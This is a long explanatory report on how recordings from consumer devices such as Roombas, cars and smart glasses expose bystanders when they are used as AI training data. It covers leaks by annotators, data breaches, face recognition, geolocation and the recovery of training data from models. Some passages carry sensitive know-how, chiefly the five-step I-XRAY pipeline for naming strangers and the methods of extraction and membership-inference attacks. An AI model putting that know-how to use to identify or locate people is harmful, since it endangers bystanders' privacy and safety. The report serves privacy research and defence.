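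None of the agreements that MIT Technology Review saw mentioned that people would look at the images. iRobot's spokesperson replied that tests involving annotation had their own terms, and that he could not be sure the testers who signed these agreements had taken part in the project in question. The people in the leaked images may therefore have signed something clearer, but outsiders cannot check because iRobot declined to share the agreements for those tests.

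Testers who knew that people would label the videos also objected. One of them, Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly but criticised the controls that let a contractor export the data. Several American testers had not known that their recordings would leave the country. iRobot had included a clause about processing data abroad only for participants outside the United States.

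iRobot said that each leaked image had a matching consent agreement. The magazine describes the woman as a tester, so she may have signed one herself. The boy could hardly have done so. An adult in his home presumably signed. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that such agreements left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". AI Incident Database's *Incident 521* lists the project's participants and the people in the images as separate groups of people harmed.

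The test robots had a sticker with a notice that they were recording video. Visitors who read it could step out of the way, but they could not learn from it that workers in another country might see the video.

### How far the people recorded are from the workers

Shortly after the magazine asked about the images in autumn 2022, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. It said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but did not answer when asked whether it would notify other participants. Guo told Marketplace that iRobot had promised measures to prevent another leak but had not said what they were. She also got the impression that iRobot objected to the images appearing online but not to contractors seeing people's faces. Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, defended collecting such data as necessary for training the robots.

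About two years passed between the posts and the end of the contract, and the warning came from journalists. This is not surprising with so many companies involved. A Venezuelan worker who saw the boy's picture in a group did not know who he was, and the boy's family had never heard of Scale AI. A warning would have had to pass from the worker to Scale AI, then to iRobot and then to the tester, and each had a reason to keep quiet. Ending the contract also did not remove any copies that group members might have saved.

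Annotating recordings in-house removes the outside vendor, but the company may still tell the people in them nothing, as the Tesla case shows.

### The same behaviour inside Tesla

*Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023), a Reuters investigation published in The National, reports that groups of Tesla employees privately shared recordings from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. Tesla had earlier outsourced its labelling to Samasource, now Sama, which supplied about 400 workers in Nairobi in 2016. Tesla was dissatisfied with the quality of the work and built its own team, which had more than 1,000 people by August 2021.

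Nine former workers told Reuters that employees shared recordings, including ones of a naked man walking towards a car, someone being dragged into a car apparently against their will, and a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. All three people were probably bystanders. The clip of the child spread through an office in San Mateo, California, in one-to-one chats. Employees shared recordings to relieve boredom and impress colleagues, and one recalled that people who became team leads had often posted funny ones. Managers sometimes stopped the sharing on public channels of the company's messaging system, but it continued in private chats until at least mid-2022.

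The evidence is weaker than in the Roomba case, because Reuters did not obtain any of the images. It contacted more than 300 former employees, and just over a dozen answered. Some of them had seen colleagues share recordings only for work purposes, and Reuters could not determine how widespread the practice was. But the accounts are detailed, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions. Two US senators, Markey and Blumenthal (2023), asked Tesla in a letter whether it restricted access to the recordings and why any restrictions had failed.

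The Tesla case shows that recordings can also leak from within the company that collects them. Tesla's labellers worked for the company, close to its engineers and under its own rules, and had no need to ask strangers for help. They shared recordings because they had access to them and found them entertaining.

As far as Reuters could learn, the car clips stayed on a messaging system that Tesla ran, and the former employees said they had not kept copies. Tesla could in principle have searched those chats, deleted the images and disciplined the people involved. iRobot and Scale AI had no such power over the Facebook group where their recordings ended up.

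In another respect, Tesla's in-house labellers were the greater risk. Seven former employees said that the labellers' software could show where a car had made a recording, which could reveal where its owner lived. Some labellers also worked near San Francisco, where they might recognise a street or a neighbour. A worker in Venezuela is very unlikely to know a boy in a North American hallway, so a vendor that receives clips without location data can endanger people less than an in-house team that has it. But outside workers can also see identifying details. Contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said that users gave personal information, including their real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

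The known cases cannot show whether vendors or in-house teams leak more often, because journalists can come across images in an online group but learn about private chats inside a company only if employees talk.

### A small model

A simple formula separates the effect of outsourcing from the effect of working conditions:

- expected leaks = clips × viewers per clip × chance that a viewer copies a clip

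Here, a leak is a copy that a viewer makes and passes on. Suppose that a company has one million clips to label. In-house, two people see each clip, the annotator and a colleague who checks the work. At a vendor, four people see it, because both the vendor and the client check. All the inputs are invented:

| Arrangement | Viewers per clip | Chance of copying | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, strict rules | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
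| In-house, lax rules | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Vendor with a secure office | 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 |
| Vendor whose staff work at home | 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 40 |

With equally strict rules, using a vendor doubles the number of leaks because more people see each clip. But the lax in-house team leaks 25 times as many clips as the vendor with a secure office. Under these assumptions, outsourcing increases the risk mainly when it moves the work to people whom nobody can supervise.

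The formula treats all clips alike, but people are much more likely to copy a shocking, funny or puzzling one, so it understates the risk for someone filmed in an embarrassing situation. It also leaves out theft by outsiders, who can take recordings that no annotator has opened.

Suppose a company stores the million clips and has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. On average it loses 10,000 clips a year, although it loses none in 99 years out of 100. If a vendor keeps a full copy with the same chance of a break-in, the average loss rises to nearly 20,000. But if the vendor deletes each clip after two weeks and the work is spread evenly over the year, it holds only about 38,000 clips at a time and adds about 385 to the average loss. In this example, the extra risk of theft depends mostly on how long the vendor keeps the clips.

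### Who actually does the work

A company that sends recordings to a vendor may not know who ends up viewing them. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes an example from late 2025. Flock sells number plate readers and AI cameras that operate in thousands of American communities, and police use them to search for vehicles. Through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, it hired workers in the Philippines to review and categorise footage, including images of people and vehicles in the United States.

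The public learned about this because Flock accidentally exposed its training materials and an online panel that tracked the annotators' work. The reporters did not accuse the annotators of misusing footage. Flock's cameras are not consumer devices, but everyone who drives past one is a bystander. Drivers had no way to find out who might look at their pictures. Blurring also offers them little protection, because Flock wants its software to detect the number plates, vehicles and clothing that a privacy filter would hide.

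Sometimes even the vendor does not know who is doing the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and sellers of annotators' accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. The accounts were mainly on Outlier, a Scale AI company. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so a resident of Spain or Canada can open an account with a genuine identity document and let someone elsewhere do the work for a share of the pay. The worker connects through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from a home in the right country.

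One dealer said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work, and the group where the reporters met him had about 1,000 members. Some of these claims may be sales talk. Another dealer took $100 from the reporters, then demanded more without handing over an account. A Kenyan who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so its checks evidently catch some. Outlier told the reporters that all contributors must pass identity verification, but did not directly answer whether it can be certain that the registered person does the work.

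The workers the reporters met mostly offered to do language, mathematics and science tasks, and AlgorithmWatch did not report that anyone had seen home recordings through a borrowed account. But if a vendor sent recordings to a borrowed account, the person watching them would not be the one who had passed the identity check and accepted the confidentiality rules.

### Many clients at one vendor

A vendor that works for several AI companies stores data from all of them. Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion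 AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The amount of data the attackers took is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed the claim, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its current projects but investigated whether its training data had been exposed.

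None of these reports mentions recordings from glasses, doorbells or other consumer devices, so the breach is not evidence that bystanders' images leaked. But the weak point was a piece of free software that the vendor used, which shows that the chain of parties who can expose data extends beyond the AI company and the vendor's staff. A bystander whose picture was on the vendor's servers would probably not know the name of any company involved.

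When several clients store data with one vendor, a single break-in can affect all of them, though the average loss does not necessarily increase. If ten clients each have their own storage with a 1% chance of a break-in every year, on average one of them suffers a break-in every ten years. If all ten use one vendor with the same 1% chance, a break-in happens on average every hundred years but affects all ten at once, so the average number of clients affected per year is the same. A large vendor can afford better security than a small client, which lowers the chance of a break-in, but it is also a more attractive target.

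The Mercor breach also exposed data about the company's contractors. At least seven class actions followed over this data, which included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). One suit alleges that the breach put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft and fraud, The Next Web (2026) reported. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

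Monitoring annotators can also harm bystanders. A vendor may install software that takes regular screenshots to check that annotators are working and not stealing data. If the software takes a screenshot while an annotator is labelling a bedroom video, the screenshot shows the bedroom. The vendor then has a second copy of that image in its staff records, and deleting the original video does not remove it.

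### What vendors and clients can do

A secure room makes copying harder because workers cannot photograph the screen, but they can still describe what they saw. Technical staff who manage the files also usually have wider access than annotators. The computers need restrictions too, since Tesla's labellers, for example, could take screenshots and post them on the company's own messaging system. A vendor that requires everyone to work in such a room also loses the home workers who make gig platforms cheap and quick to expand.

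With screen-only access, the recording stays on the client's servers and the annotator sees only a video stream of it. This addresses Igor's complaint about exporting data, and the vendor has no store of recordings for hackers to steal. But the software has to block screenshots as well as downloads, and an annotator at home can still film the screen with a phone.

Clients can also split recordings among workers. Dzieza told Marketplace that annotation tasks are often so small that workers cannot tell what they are training the AI to do. A client could cut each picture into tiles, so that the worker who labels the hallway floor never sees the boy lying on it. But another worker would still see his face, and more people would see part of the picture. If the client cuts it into six tiles and a different pair of workers checks each one, 12 people see part of it. Nobody can describe a whole scene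 from one tile. Shapes are also harder to recognise without their surroundings, so the Venezuelan workers would have had even more reason to ask for help online.

A watermark is an often invisible mark in a recording that can identify the account that opened it. If a copy turns up online, the company can trace it to that account, and workers who know this may be less willing to share recordings. The mark does not prevent leaks, and cropping or photographing the picture can damage it. Someone also has to find the copy, which is difficult when it circulates in a private group. If the worker was using a borrowed account, the mark identifies the wrong person.

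An auditor can find out within minutes whether annotators are able to download clips by trying it with an ordinary annotator's account. Finding annotators who share clips is much harder. If two of a vendor's 1,000 annotators do so and an auditor picks 50 at random for a thorough check, the chance of picking at least one of the two is only about 10%. Checking a vendor's written policies would reveal even less. iRobot had promised its testers that it would vet its vendors, but the workers still posted the images.

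Labelling by machine reduces the number of people who see the recordings. Tesla increasingly automated its labelling and closed its San Mateo labelling centre in 2022, although it still had 675 labelling staff in Buffalo, New York, in February 2023. In the example of the vendor whose staff work at home, software that labelled 95% of the clips would leave 50,000 for people and cut the expected leaks from 40 to 2. People would still have to check a sample of the software's labels and label the clips that are difficult for the software, which are more likely to be intimate. If the software runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the recordings.

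A client can avoid some of these risks by removing some recordings before sending the rest to a vendor. iRobot says that the Roombas it sells delete any image in which they detect a person, which protects everyone the software recognises. It kept images of people from its test robots because it wanted realistic pictures. But the image of the woman on the toilet contained nothing for annotators to label, so iRobot could have left it out.

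## How a stranger in a recording can be identified, and what follows

The Venezuelan workers who saw the boy on the hallway floor did not know who he was, but this anonymity protects people only as long as nobody tries to identify them. Re-identification means linking an unnamed person in a recording to a name or to other records. The face is the most direct way to do this, but a voice, a jacket or the view from a window can also be enough.

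### How software matches faces

Software first finds a face in the picture and crops it. A model then turns the crop into a vector, a list of numbers that a face registry would store as a template. Developers train the model on photos of many people until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people do not. The trained model also works on people who were not in its training data, so a single photo is enough to add a stranger to a database.

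To compare two faces, the software usually calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

- similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The term a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. A stored photo of Maria gives (3, 4), and a new picture gives (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. A third picture gives (5, 0), and its similarity to Maria's photo is only 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6.

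The developer has to choose a threshold above which the software reports a match. At 0.8, it would name the person in the second picture as Maria and reject the third. Raising the threshold makes the software miss Maria more often but confuse fewer strangers with her. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold.

### Why large databases produce false matches

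A phone that unlocks when it sees its owner's face makes one comparison. To identify a stranger, software has to compare the face with everyone in the database, and rare errors add up. With the figures from the face registry example, one million enrolled faces and a false-match rate of one in a million, the calculation is:

- expected false matches per search = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

On average, a search returns one wrong person, even when the stranger is not in the database. Some searches return none, and others return two or three.

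If one in ten strangers is enrolled and the software finds 90% of those who are, 1,000 searches will return the right person 90 times and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the matches are correct. Showing only the best match raises this only to about 14%. As with the registry, about 63% of the 910 searches without a correct match still return someone, which makes about 575 wrong names against 90 right ones.

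Good software can reach a much lower false-match rate with sharp frontal photos, but bystanders' faces are often small, dark or turned away. False matches are also more likely between relatives, because they look alike. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some demographic groups as for others.

### Voices, walks and clothes

Voice matching works in much the same way, using a vector calculated from a few seconds of speech. The EDPB points out that advanced microphones in some glasses can record background conversations in which the wearer takes no part. Noise and overlapping speech make these recordings hard to match. To name the speaker, someone also needs a recording already linked to that person's name. Podcasters, for example, have published many hours of their own speech. A company with a voice assistant has recordings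 of its customers, so in principle it could more easily name a bystander who has an account with it.

Software can also recognise people from their walk by following the outline of the body over several steps. This is difficult with camera glasses, because the camera moves with the wearer's head. Clothing is easier to match, but only until the person changes outfit. Both methods mainly link recordings of the same person and do not supply a name. But if one of those recordings shows the name, the person can be identified in the others too.

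Strangers in a recording can often be identified without recognition software. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg authority considers people identifiable through distinctive clothing, a visible name badge, or the person wearing the camera talking about them by name with the assistant. The waiter in the café example may wear a badge that reads "Luca" while the restaurant's name is printed on the menu, and blurring his face would hide neither name.

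### Finding out where someone was

A photo file can contain the time and coordinates at which the photo was taken. Coordinates with four decimal places locate a camera to within about 11 metres, which is enough to pick out a house. A company can delete this information before it passes the file on, but the picture may still show where it was taken.

People trying to work out where a photo was taken look for clues such as road markings, sign styles and vegetation. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tests how well AI models can do this from such clues alone, with the location data removed from the files.

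Until recently, specialised systems seemed to be the best at working out where a photo was taken. Many of them infer the location from similar images in a large reference collection. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, suspected that these systems partly recognised the photographer instead of the place, because one person's photos often share a camera, habits and a region. In four of the five standard tests they examined, between 56% and 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference collection.

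The team rebuilt the reference collections for two of these tests without images by the photographers who took the test photos. For comparison, it made collections of the same size by removing images at random. On the test with street-level images, the specialised system PLONK named the correct country for 73.2% of images with the comparison collection, but for 46.6% without the photographers' images. Two other methods lost between 26 and 39 percentage points. Removing random images changed the results by at most 1.24 points. On the second test, with photos from the picture-sharing site Flickr, the share of images that three methods located to within a kilometre fell by 9 to 13 percentage points without the photographers' images.

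General AI models don't use such a collection, so the change did not affect their scores. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rose to first and second place on both tests. An annotator or a stalker doesn't need a specialised tool, because an ordinary assistant does at least as well with pictures by an unknown photographer.

The experiment also suggests that people with public photo collections are easier to locate. If the wearer has posted hundreds of holiday and street pictures, a system with access to them may work out where a new picture was taken by recognising the wearer's habits. The bystander in the new picture has no control over what the wearer posted years ago.

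Neither test used pictures from smart glasses, and a dim kitchen offers fewer clues than a street. Knowing the country is also not enough to find someone's home. Even a guess accurate to within a kilometre covers about 3.1 square kilometres, which would contain about 12,500 people in a city with 4,000 inhabitants per square kilometre. A school crest on a child's jumper could narrow that to a few hundred.

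### Identifying the person behind the camera

First-person video rarely shows the wearer's face, but it can reveal a lot about them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoPrivacy*, tested this with 5,625 clips from 839 participants in 131 places, and with 4,000 more that 112 people recorded at home. An outside camera also recorded the scene in each clip.

The team gave AI models only the first-person video and asked for the wearer's gender, race and age group. It also asked them to find other videos of the same wearer, place or moment. The models were 70 to 80% accurate on identity, place, gender and race. They could guess race and gender without extra training, partly from the wearer's hands.

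The study used two categories for gender, so random guessing would be right about half the time. To identify someone, the software only had to find the same person among the participants' videos, which is much easier than finding one person in a whole city.

Identifying the wearer of camera glasses can also help identify the people they film. If someone can name the wearer, the woman in a bedroom video is probably the wearer's partner, and the children in a breakfast video are probably the wearer's children.

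Li and colleagues also tested an attack that combines the two kinds of camera. It searches a collection of outside recordings for the person who wore the glasses, then analyses the matches along with the footage from the glasses. This made the guesses about gender, race and age more accurate. In real life the outside recordings might come from a neighbour's doorbell, so a wearer's privacy can also depend on cameras that record the wearer as a bystander.

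### The Harvard demonstration

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that anyone with some programming skill could already combine these techniques. They called their project I-XRAY, and it used ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses:

1. The glasses streamed video live to Instagram.
2. A program on a computer watched the stream and picked out faces.
3. It sent each face to PimEyes, a search engine that finds web pages with pictures of similar faces.
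4. A language model read those pages and worked out a name.
5. The program looked up the name on a people-search site, which could supply a home address and phone number.

The results appeared on a phone. The students tried the system on fellow students and strangers. In their video, they spoke to some people as if they had met before. They did not release the code, and they explained how people could have themselves removed from the search services.

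The fourth step partly addresses the problem of false matches, because wrong faces usually lead to pages with different names, while the right person's name may appear on several pages. But a video of successful attempts cannot show how often the system named the wrong person. The system would also have found little about someone with few pictures online, such as most young children.

Meta had supplied only the camera and the stream. The students had to add the recognition themselves, with services that anyone could use.

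### The face-recognition code in Meta's app

By January 2026 Meta had built much of a facial recognition system, known internally as NameTag, into the app that accompanies its Ray-Ban smart glasses. The app was on more than 50 million phones. WIRED revealed this on 4 June 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026).

Meta's smart glasses app contained three models, one to detect faces, one to crop them and one to turn them into vectors, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). The app would have compared each vector with a database on the wearer's phone and shown a "Person recognised" alert if it found a match. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, examined the app's code and confirmed that it contained the system. Each vector had 2,048 numbers.

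Wearers could not switch the system on. But another researcher connected a phone to a computer using debug mode, a setting for developers, and added a face to the database by hand. The glasses then recognised that face when it came into view. This is good evidence that the main parts worked, but not that Meta had used them to identify strangers.

The system's handling of faces it did not recognise was the most worrying part for bystanders. According to WIRED, the software cropped and indexed these faces and stored them on the phone for later processing. An activated version could therefore have collected biometric data on people who had no account and no connection to the wearer. If the wearer later learned a person's name, the app might have been able to attach it to every earlier sighting of that person. Turning off AI training would not have prevented this, because the comparison took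 place on the phone.

Meta's engineers reportedly considered two versions of the feature. One would recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other anyone with a public account. The second would produce far more false matches. With the first, suppose a wearer has 500 connections and passes 200 strangers a day, and the false-match rate is one in a million per comparison. The glasses would then show a wrong name about once every ten days. That seems tolerable for one person, but ten million wearers would get a million wrong names a day.

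A public database would be far larger. The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor* reports that the app also contained software from Rank One, under a licence that WIRED says covers up to 10 million face templates. Meta never switched that software on for users either. The size of the licence does not show how many faces Meta intended to use, but with 10 million faces, the same error rate would produce ten false matches per search. To reduce that to one false match per hundred searches, the false-match rate would have to be one in a billion.

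Meta removed nearly all of the code in an update on 5 June, according to EFF, a day after WIRED's report. Before the report, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone had said that "the feature does not exist". Afterwards he called it "purely exploratory" and said Meta had made no final decision. Meta did not tell WIRED how long the app would keep unrecognised faces, or whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers. It also did not say whether the feature would return. More than 70 advocacy organisations have urged the company to abandon it.

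The four empty tables that Hamburg's investigators found in the app's storage may be traces of the same system. Table names such as "face_group" and "face_low_confidence_pair" would suit a program that groups pictures of the same face and sets doubtful pairs aside. The investigators found no evidence that face recognition was active. They distinguished it from face detection, which the software uses to mask faces with a circle before it stores some images.

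PPC Land attributes the difference from the American findings to the version of the software that Hamburg tested. Both findings could also be true of the same version, since the American researcher had to add a face by hand before the system could recognise anyone, and the feature's tables would be empty if no one had used it.

### Which harms have happened and which people fear

Identifying a stranger makes most other harms from a recording worse, but some can occur without it. The table also distinguishes harms caused by the recording itself from harms that depend on its use for training.

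| Harm to a non-user | Documented or feared | Would it remain without AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers see an intimate scene | Documented | Much less often |
| Someone publishes a secret recording | Documented | Yes |
| Stalking | Documented with published photos, feared with device recordings | Yes |
| False identification | Documented in police work, feared with glasses | Yes |
| Conclusions about health, religion or sexuality from places | Documented with phone data, feared with recordings | Yes |
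| Changed behaviour in public | Feared, with some support from surveys | Mostly |

The exposure of intimate scenes is the clearest harm from training. Workers in Nairobi and Venezuela saw people in bedrooms and bathrooms because companies needed recordings labeled to train their models. The people recorded lost privacy even though none of those workers is known to have identified anyone.

Secret filming does not require AI, so a ban on AI training would not have helped the women in two cases that journalists at the German broadcaster SWR documented. Nicolaus reports that people wearing smart glasses allegedly filmed the women without their knowledge, one by the Alster in Hamburg and the other at the Munich Oktoberfest. Such videos end up on Instagram, Facebook or TikTok.

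Privacy advocates warned that NameTag could let stalkers and abusers identify strangers, and *Where on Earth?* names stalking as a risk of locating pictures. There is no known case of someone matching recordings from glasses in this way, but a stalker has located a victim from a picture. In 2019 Japanese police arrested a man accused of assaulting a pop singer. He reportedly said that he had recognised her railway station from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie. He searched online street images by hand, and AI models now make the same search quicker. The singer had published the selfie herself, whereas a bystander may not know that a picture exists.

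False identification can harm someone who was never near the camera. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter on a shop's security video. If smart glasses misidentified someone, the wearer might act on the wrong name, for instance by confronting a stranger. Such errors would be harder to document than an arrest because nobody outside the company would record them.

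The places people visit can reveal things they prefer to keep private. In 2021 a senior Catholic official in the United States resigned after a newsletter used location data from a dating app to trace his phone to gay bars. A doorbell camera opposite a clinic or a mosque could reveal similar patterns by recording the same people each time they return. The EDPB lists medical facilities among the places where using smart glasses is especially sensitive. Conclusions drawn from these visits can also be wrong, since someone who enters a cancer clinic every morning may be a cleaner there.

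The EDPB also fears that people who feel watched will change their behaviour and act less spontaneously. Many bystanders in Wang and colleagues' survey expected to react defensively, but it is hard to measure how many do, because someone who stays away from a swimming pool, for example, doesn't file a complaint. Camera glasses can change people's behaviour even when they are switched off.

A wearer who turns off training therefore protects bystanders from only some of these harms. The Hamburg authority still considers training a separate intrusion. Training moves a stranger's data from the wearer's private life into a company's product development. The effect may be permanent, because a model can absorb personal data that someone may later extract, and deleting the original recording would not remove that data from the model.

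## What a trained model keeps of the people in its data

A trained model can retain specific training examples that someone can later recover or detect, which researchers call memorisation. This happens even though a model usually has far too few parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, to store all its training examples. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, can reproduce some of its training pictures almost exactly. It has 890 million parameters and learned from 160 million images, which is fewer than six parameters per image, while a single picture at the size it generates consists of 786,432 values.

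### Why some examples stay

For most pictures, the model can reduce its error by learning general patterns. A photo of a kitchen that looks like thousands of others changes the parameters in much the same way as the others do, so the model keeps little that is specific to it. The model keeps more of repeated and unusual pictures. If a photo occurs 100 times in the data, the software adjusts the parameters to it 100 times as often. If a picture resembles nothing else in the data, the model can reduce its error on it only by keeping something of that picture.

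Recordings from consumer devices can be both repetitive and unusual. Ten minutes of continuous video in a café may contain hundreds of nearly identical frames of the person at the next table. A company can delete near-duplicates before training, but this doesn't protect people in unusual pictures. Companies that select recordings in which the model failed probably collect more unusual pictures.

### Extraction and membership inference

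In an extraction attack, someone recovers a training example from the model. In membership inference, someone who already has an example tests whether the developer trained on it. A stranger who extracted the café picture would see the waiter's face, whereas someone using membership inference would already have the picture and would learn only that it was in the training data.

Learning that a person's data are in a dataset can reveal something sensitive about them. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of someone who works out that Alex's data are in a dataset about a rowing club and so learns that Alex is a member. If the dataset came from a clinic, the same inference would reveal a fact about Alex's health.

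The simplest membership test measures the model's error on an example, which is usually lower if the model was trained on it. A better test trains many comparison models, some with the example and some without it, and checks which group the tested model resembles.

### The first experiments on image generators

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the best-known early experiments. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a written prompt. The researchers generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, 175 million in all. Different runs normally give different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorised image and compared it with the original.

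They also tried Imagen, a Google model that was not public, and searched both models for unusual pictures:

| Model | Training images targeted | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94, plus 13 that reviewers recognised by eye |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, but the researchers had deliberately looked for duplicated images. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the recovered images. The three unusual images recovered from Imagen are more relevant to bystanders because each appeared only once in its training data. The researchers attribute Imagen's higher recovery rate to its larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

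The team then trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. It found copies of 1,280 training images, 2.5% of the collection, among a million generated pictures. The best version of membership inference detected far more, 44% of the training images, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. This method needed full access to the model, as well as comparison models trained on similar data.

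### Later results, including models that combine vision and language

Small training sets remain vulnerable to extraction. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) studies image generators that users had trained further on a few pictures, for instance of one person or one artist's work. Its method used the difference between the original and adapted models to recover about a fifth of the added pictures in most cases. A company that adapts a general model to a small set of home recordings would create similar conditions.

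Large training sets offer some protection. In 2025 Bonnaire and colleagues found that diffusion models first learn to generate good new pictures and only later begin to reproduce training pictures. The time before reproduction begins grows in proportion to the number of training images, while the time needed to learn to generate good pictures stays about the same. A developer with a large dataset can therefore stop training between those two points. Nasr and colleagues had found that membership inference became more successful as their models improved, but they trained each model on only 25,000 images, which may have left little time between the two.

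The assistant in a pair of glasses usually answers in words, so nobody can ask it to print a training picture, but it may still retain facts from one. In 2024 Pinto and colleagues trained models to answer questions about scanned documents, then removed the relevant part of the page and asked again. Some models still gave the right answer, including personal details that had appeared in only one training document. A model could likewise retain the contents of a letter on a kitchen table or a name badge if annotators had written them into a training answer.

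Jayaraman and colleagues, also in 2024, tested models that learn to match pictures with captions. They checked whether a model had retained objects that were in a training picture but not in its caption, by comparing it with a model that was not trained on that picture. They found such retention even in a model trained on 50 million pairs of pictures and captions. Hiding random parts of the captions during training reduced retention but also lowered performance somewhat.

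Membership inference also works on chat assistants. In 2025 Hu and colleagues tried it on LLaVA, an openly available model that answers questions about pictures. Their best attack tested whether a whole group of five examples came from the training data. It scored above 0.8 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1, but was less reliable on single examples.

These attacks are also getting easier to run. The EDPB thinks most known techniques for re-identifying people now run on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to cut the time and cost further. The regulator's guidelines contain no measurements to support this forecast.

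### A bystander who appears once in the background

None of these experiments tested what a model keeps of a person who walks once through the background of a video. The results suggest that extracting a picture of such a person is unlikely, because the street around them is ordinary, their face covers few pixels, and the software may have blurred it before training. But the three unusual images extracted from Imagen show that one appearance in the training data can be enough for extraction. Applying Imagen's rate of 3 in 500 to bystanders would be misleading, because the team chose the 500 most unusual pictures.

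Jayaraman and colleagues' test comes closest to the case of a bystander because it concerns details that nobody described. However, it measured kinds of objects, and a model that has kept the fact that a person was in a picture may not have kept anything that identifies them.

The risk is probably higher for people whom a device records repeatedly, such as the wearer's partner. A model can learn what someone looks like even without near-identical pictures. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture that matched no training image. Their definition did not count this as memorisation, but they warned that it could still harm privacy. A private person's face would also have to be linked to a name, for example in a caption, before someone could ask for it in this way.

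There appears to be no public test of this kind for the assistants in consumer glasses. The manufacturers could run one by adding recordings of actors with invented names to the training data, some once and some many times, and then trying to get the names and scenes back out of the model. Outsiders cannot do this, because they do not choose the training data.

### When a model counts as personal data

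If a model still contains personal data, European data protection law applies to the model as well as to the recordings. The European Data Protection Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* on 17 December 2024, after the Irish data protection authority asked for a common position. The board takes the view that a model can "absorb" personal data in its parameters even if its developer never meant it to reveal any. Regulators therefore cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

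To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone can extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant
- the likelihood that someone obtains the data by asking the model questions, even by accident, is insignificant

When regulators judge whether a trained model is anonymous, they have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data out of it. A model that anyone can download needs stronger protection than one that only a few employees can use. Some models automatically fail this test, such as one that a developer has trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

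The company has to provide the evidence. Regulators can ask how it chose and filtered the data, whether it used differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, and whether it tested the model against known attacks. Passing those tests shows only that the model resists the attacks that were tried. A company that cannot document effective measures may breach the GDPR for that reason alone.

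The draft guidelines of July 2026 update the older test for anonymity on which the opinion relied. They suggest comparing what someone can infer about a person from two versions of the data, one produced with that person's records and one without. If the inference is possible only from the version with the records, the data relate to that person. This test closely resembles membership inference with comparison models. Applying it to a large model would mean retraining the model, so few companies are likely to do it for individuals.

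Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, an attack that identifies a single person can be enough, but the attacker must be able to tell which result is right. Nasr and colleagues could do this when they ranked 175 million pictures from Stable Diffusion and identified 50 memorised images with no false alarms. The EDPB consulted on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

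### Hamburg's different view

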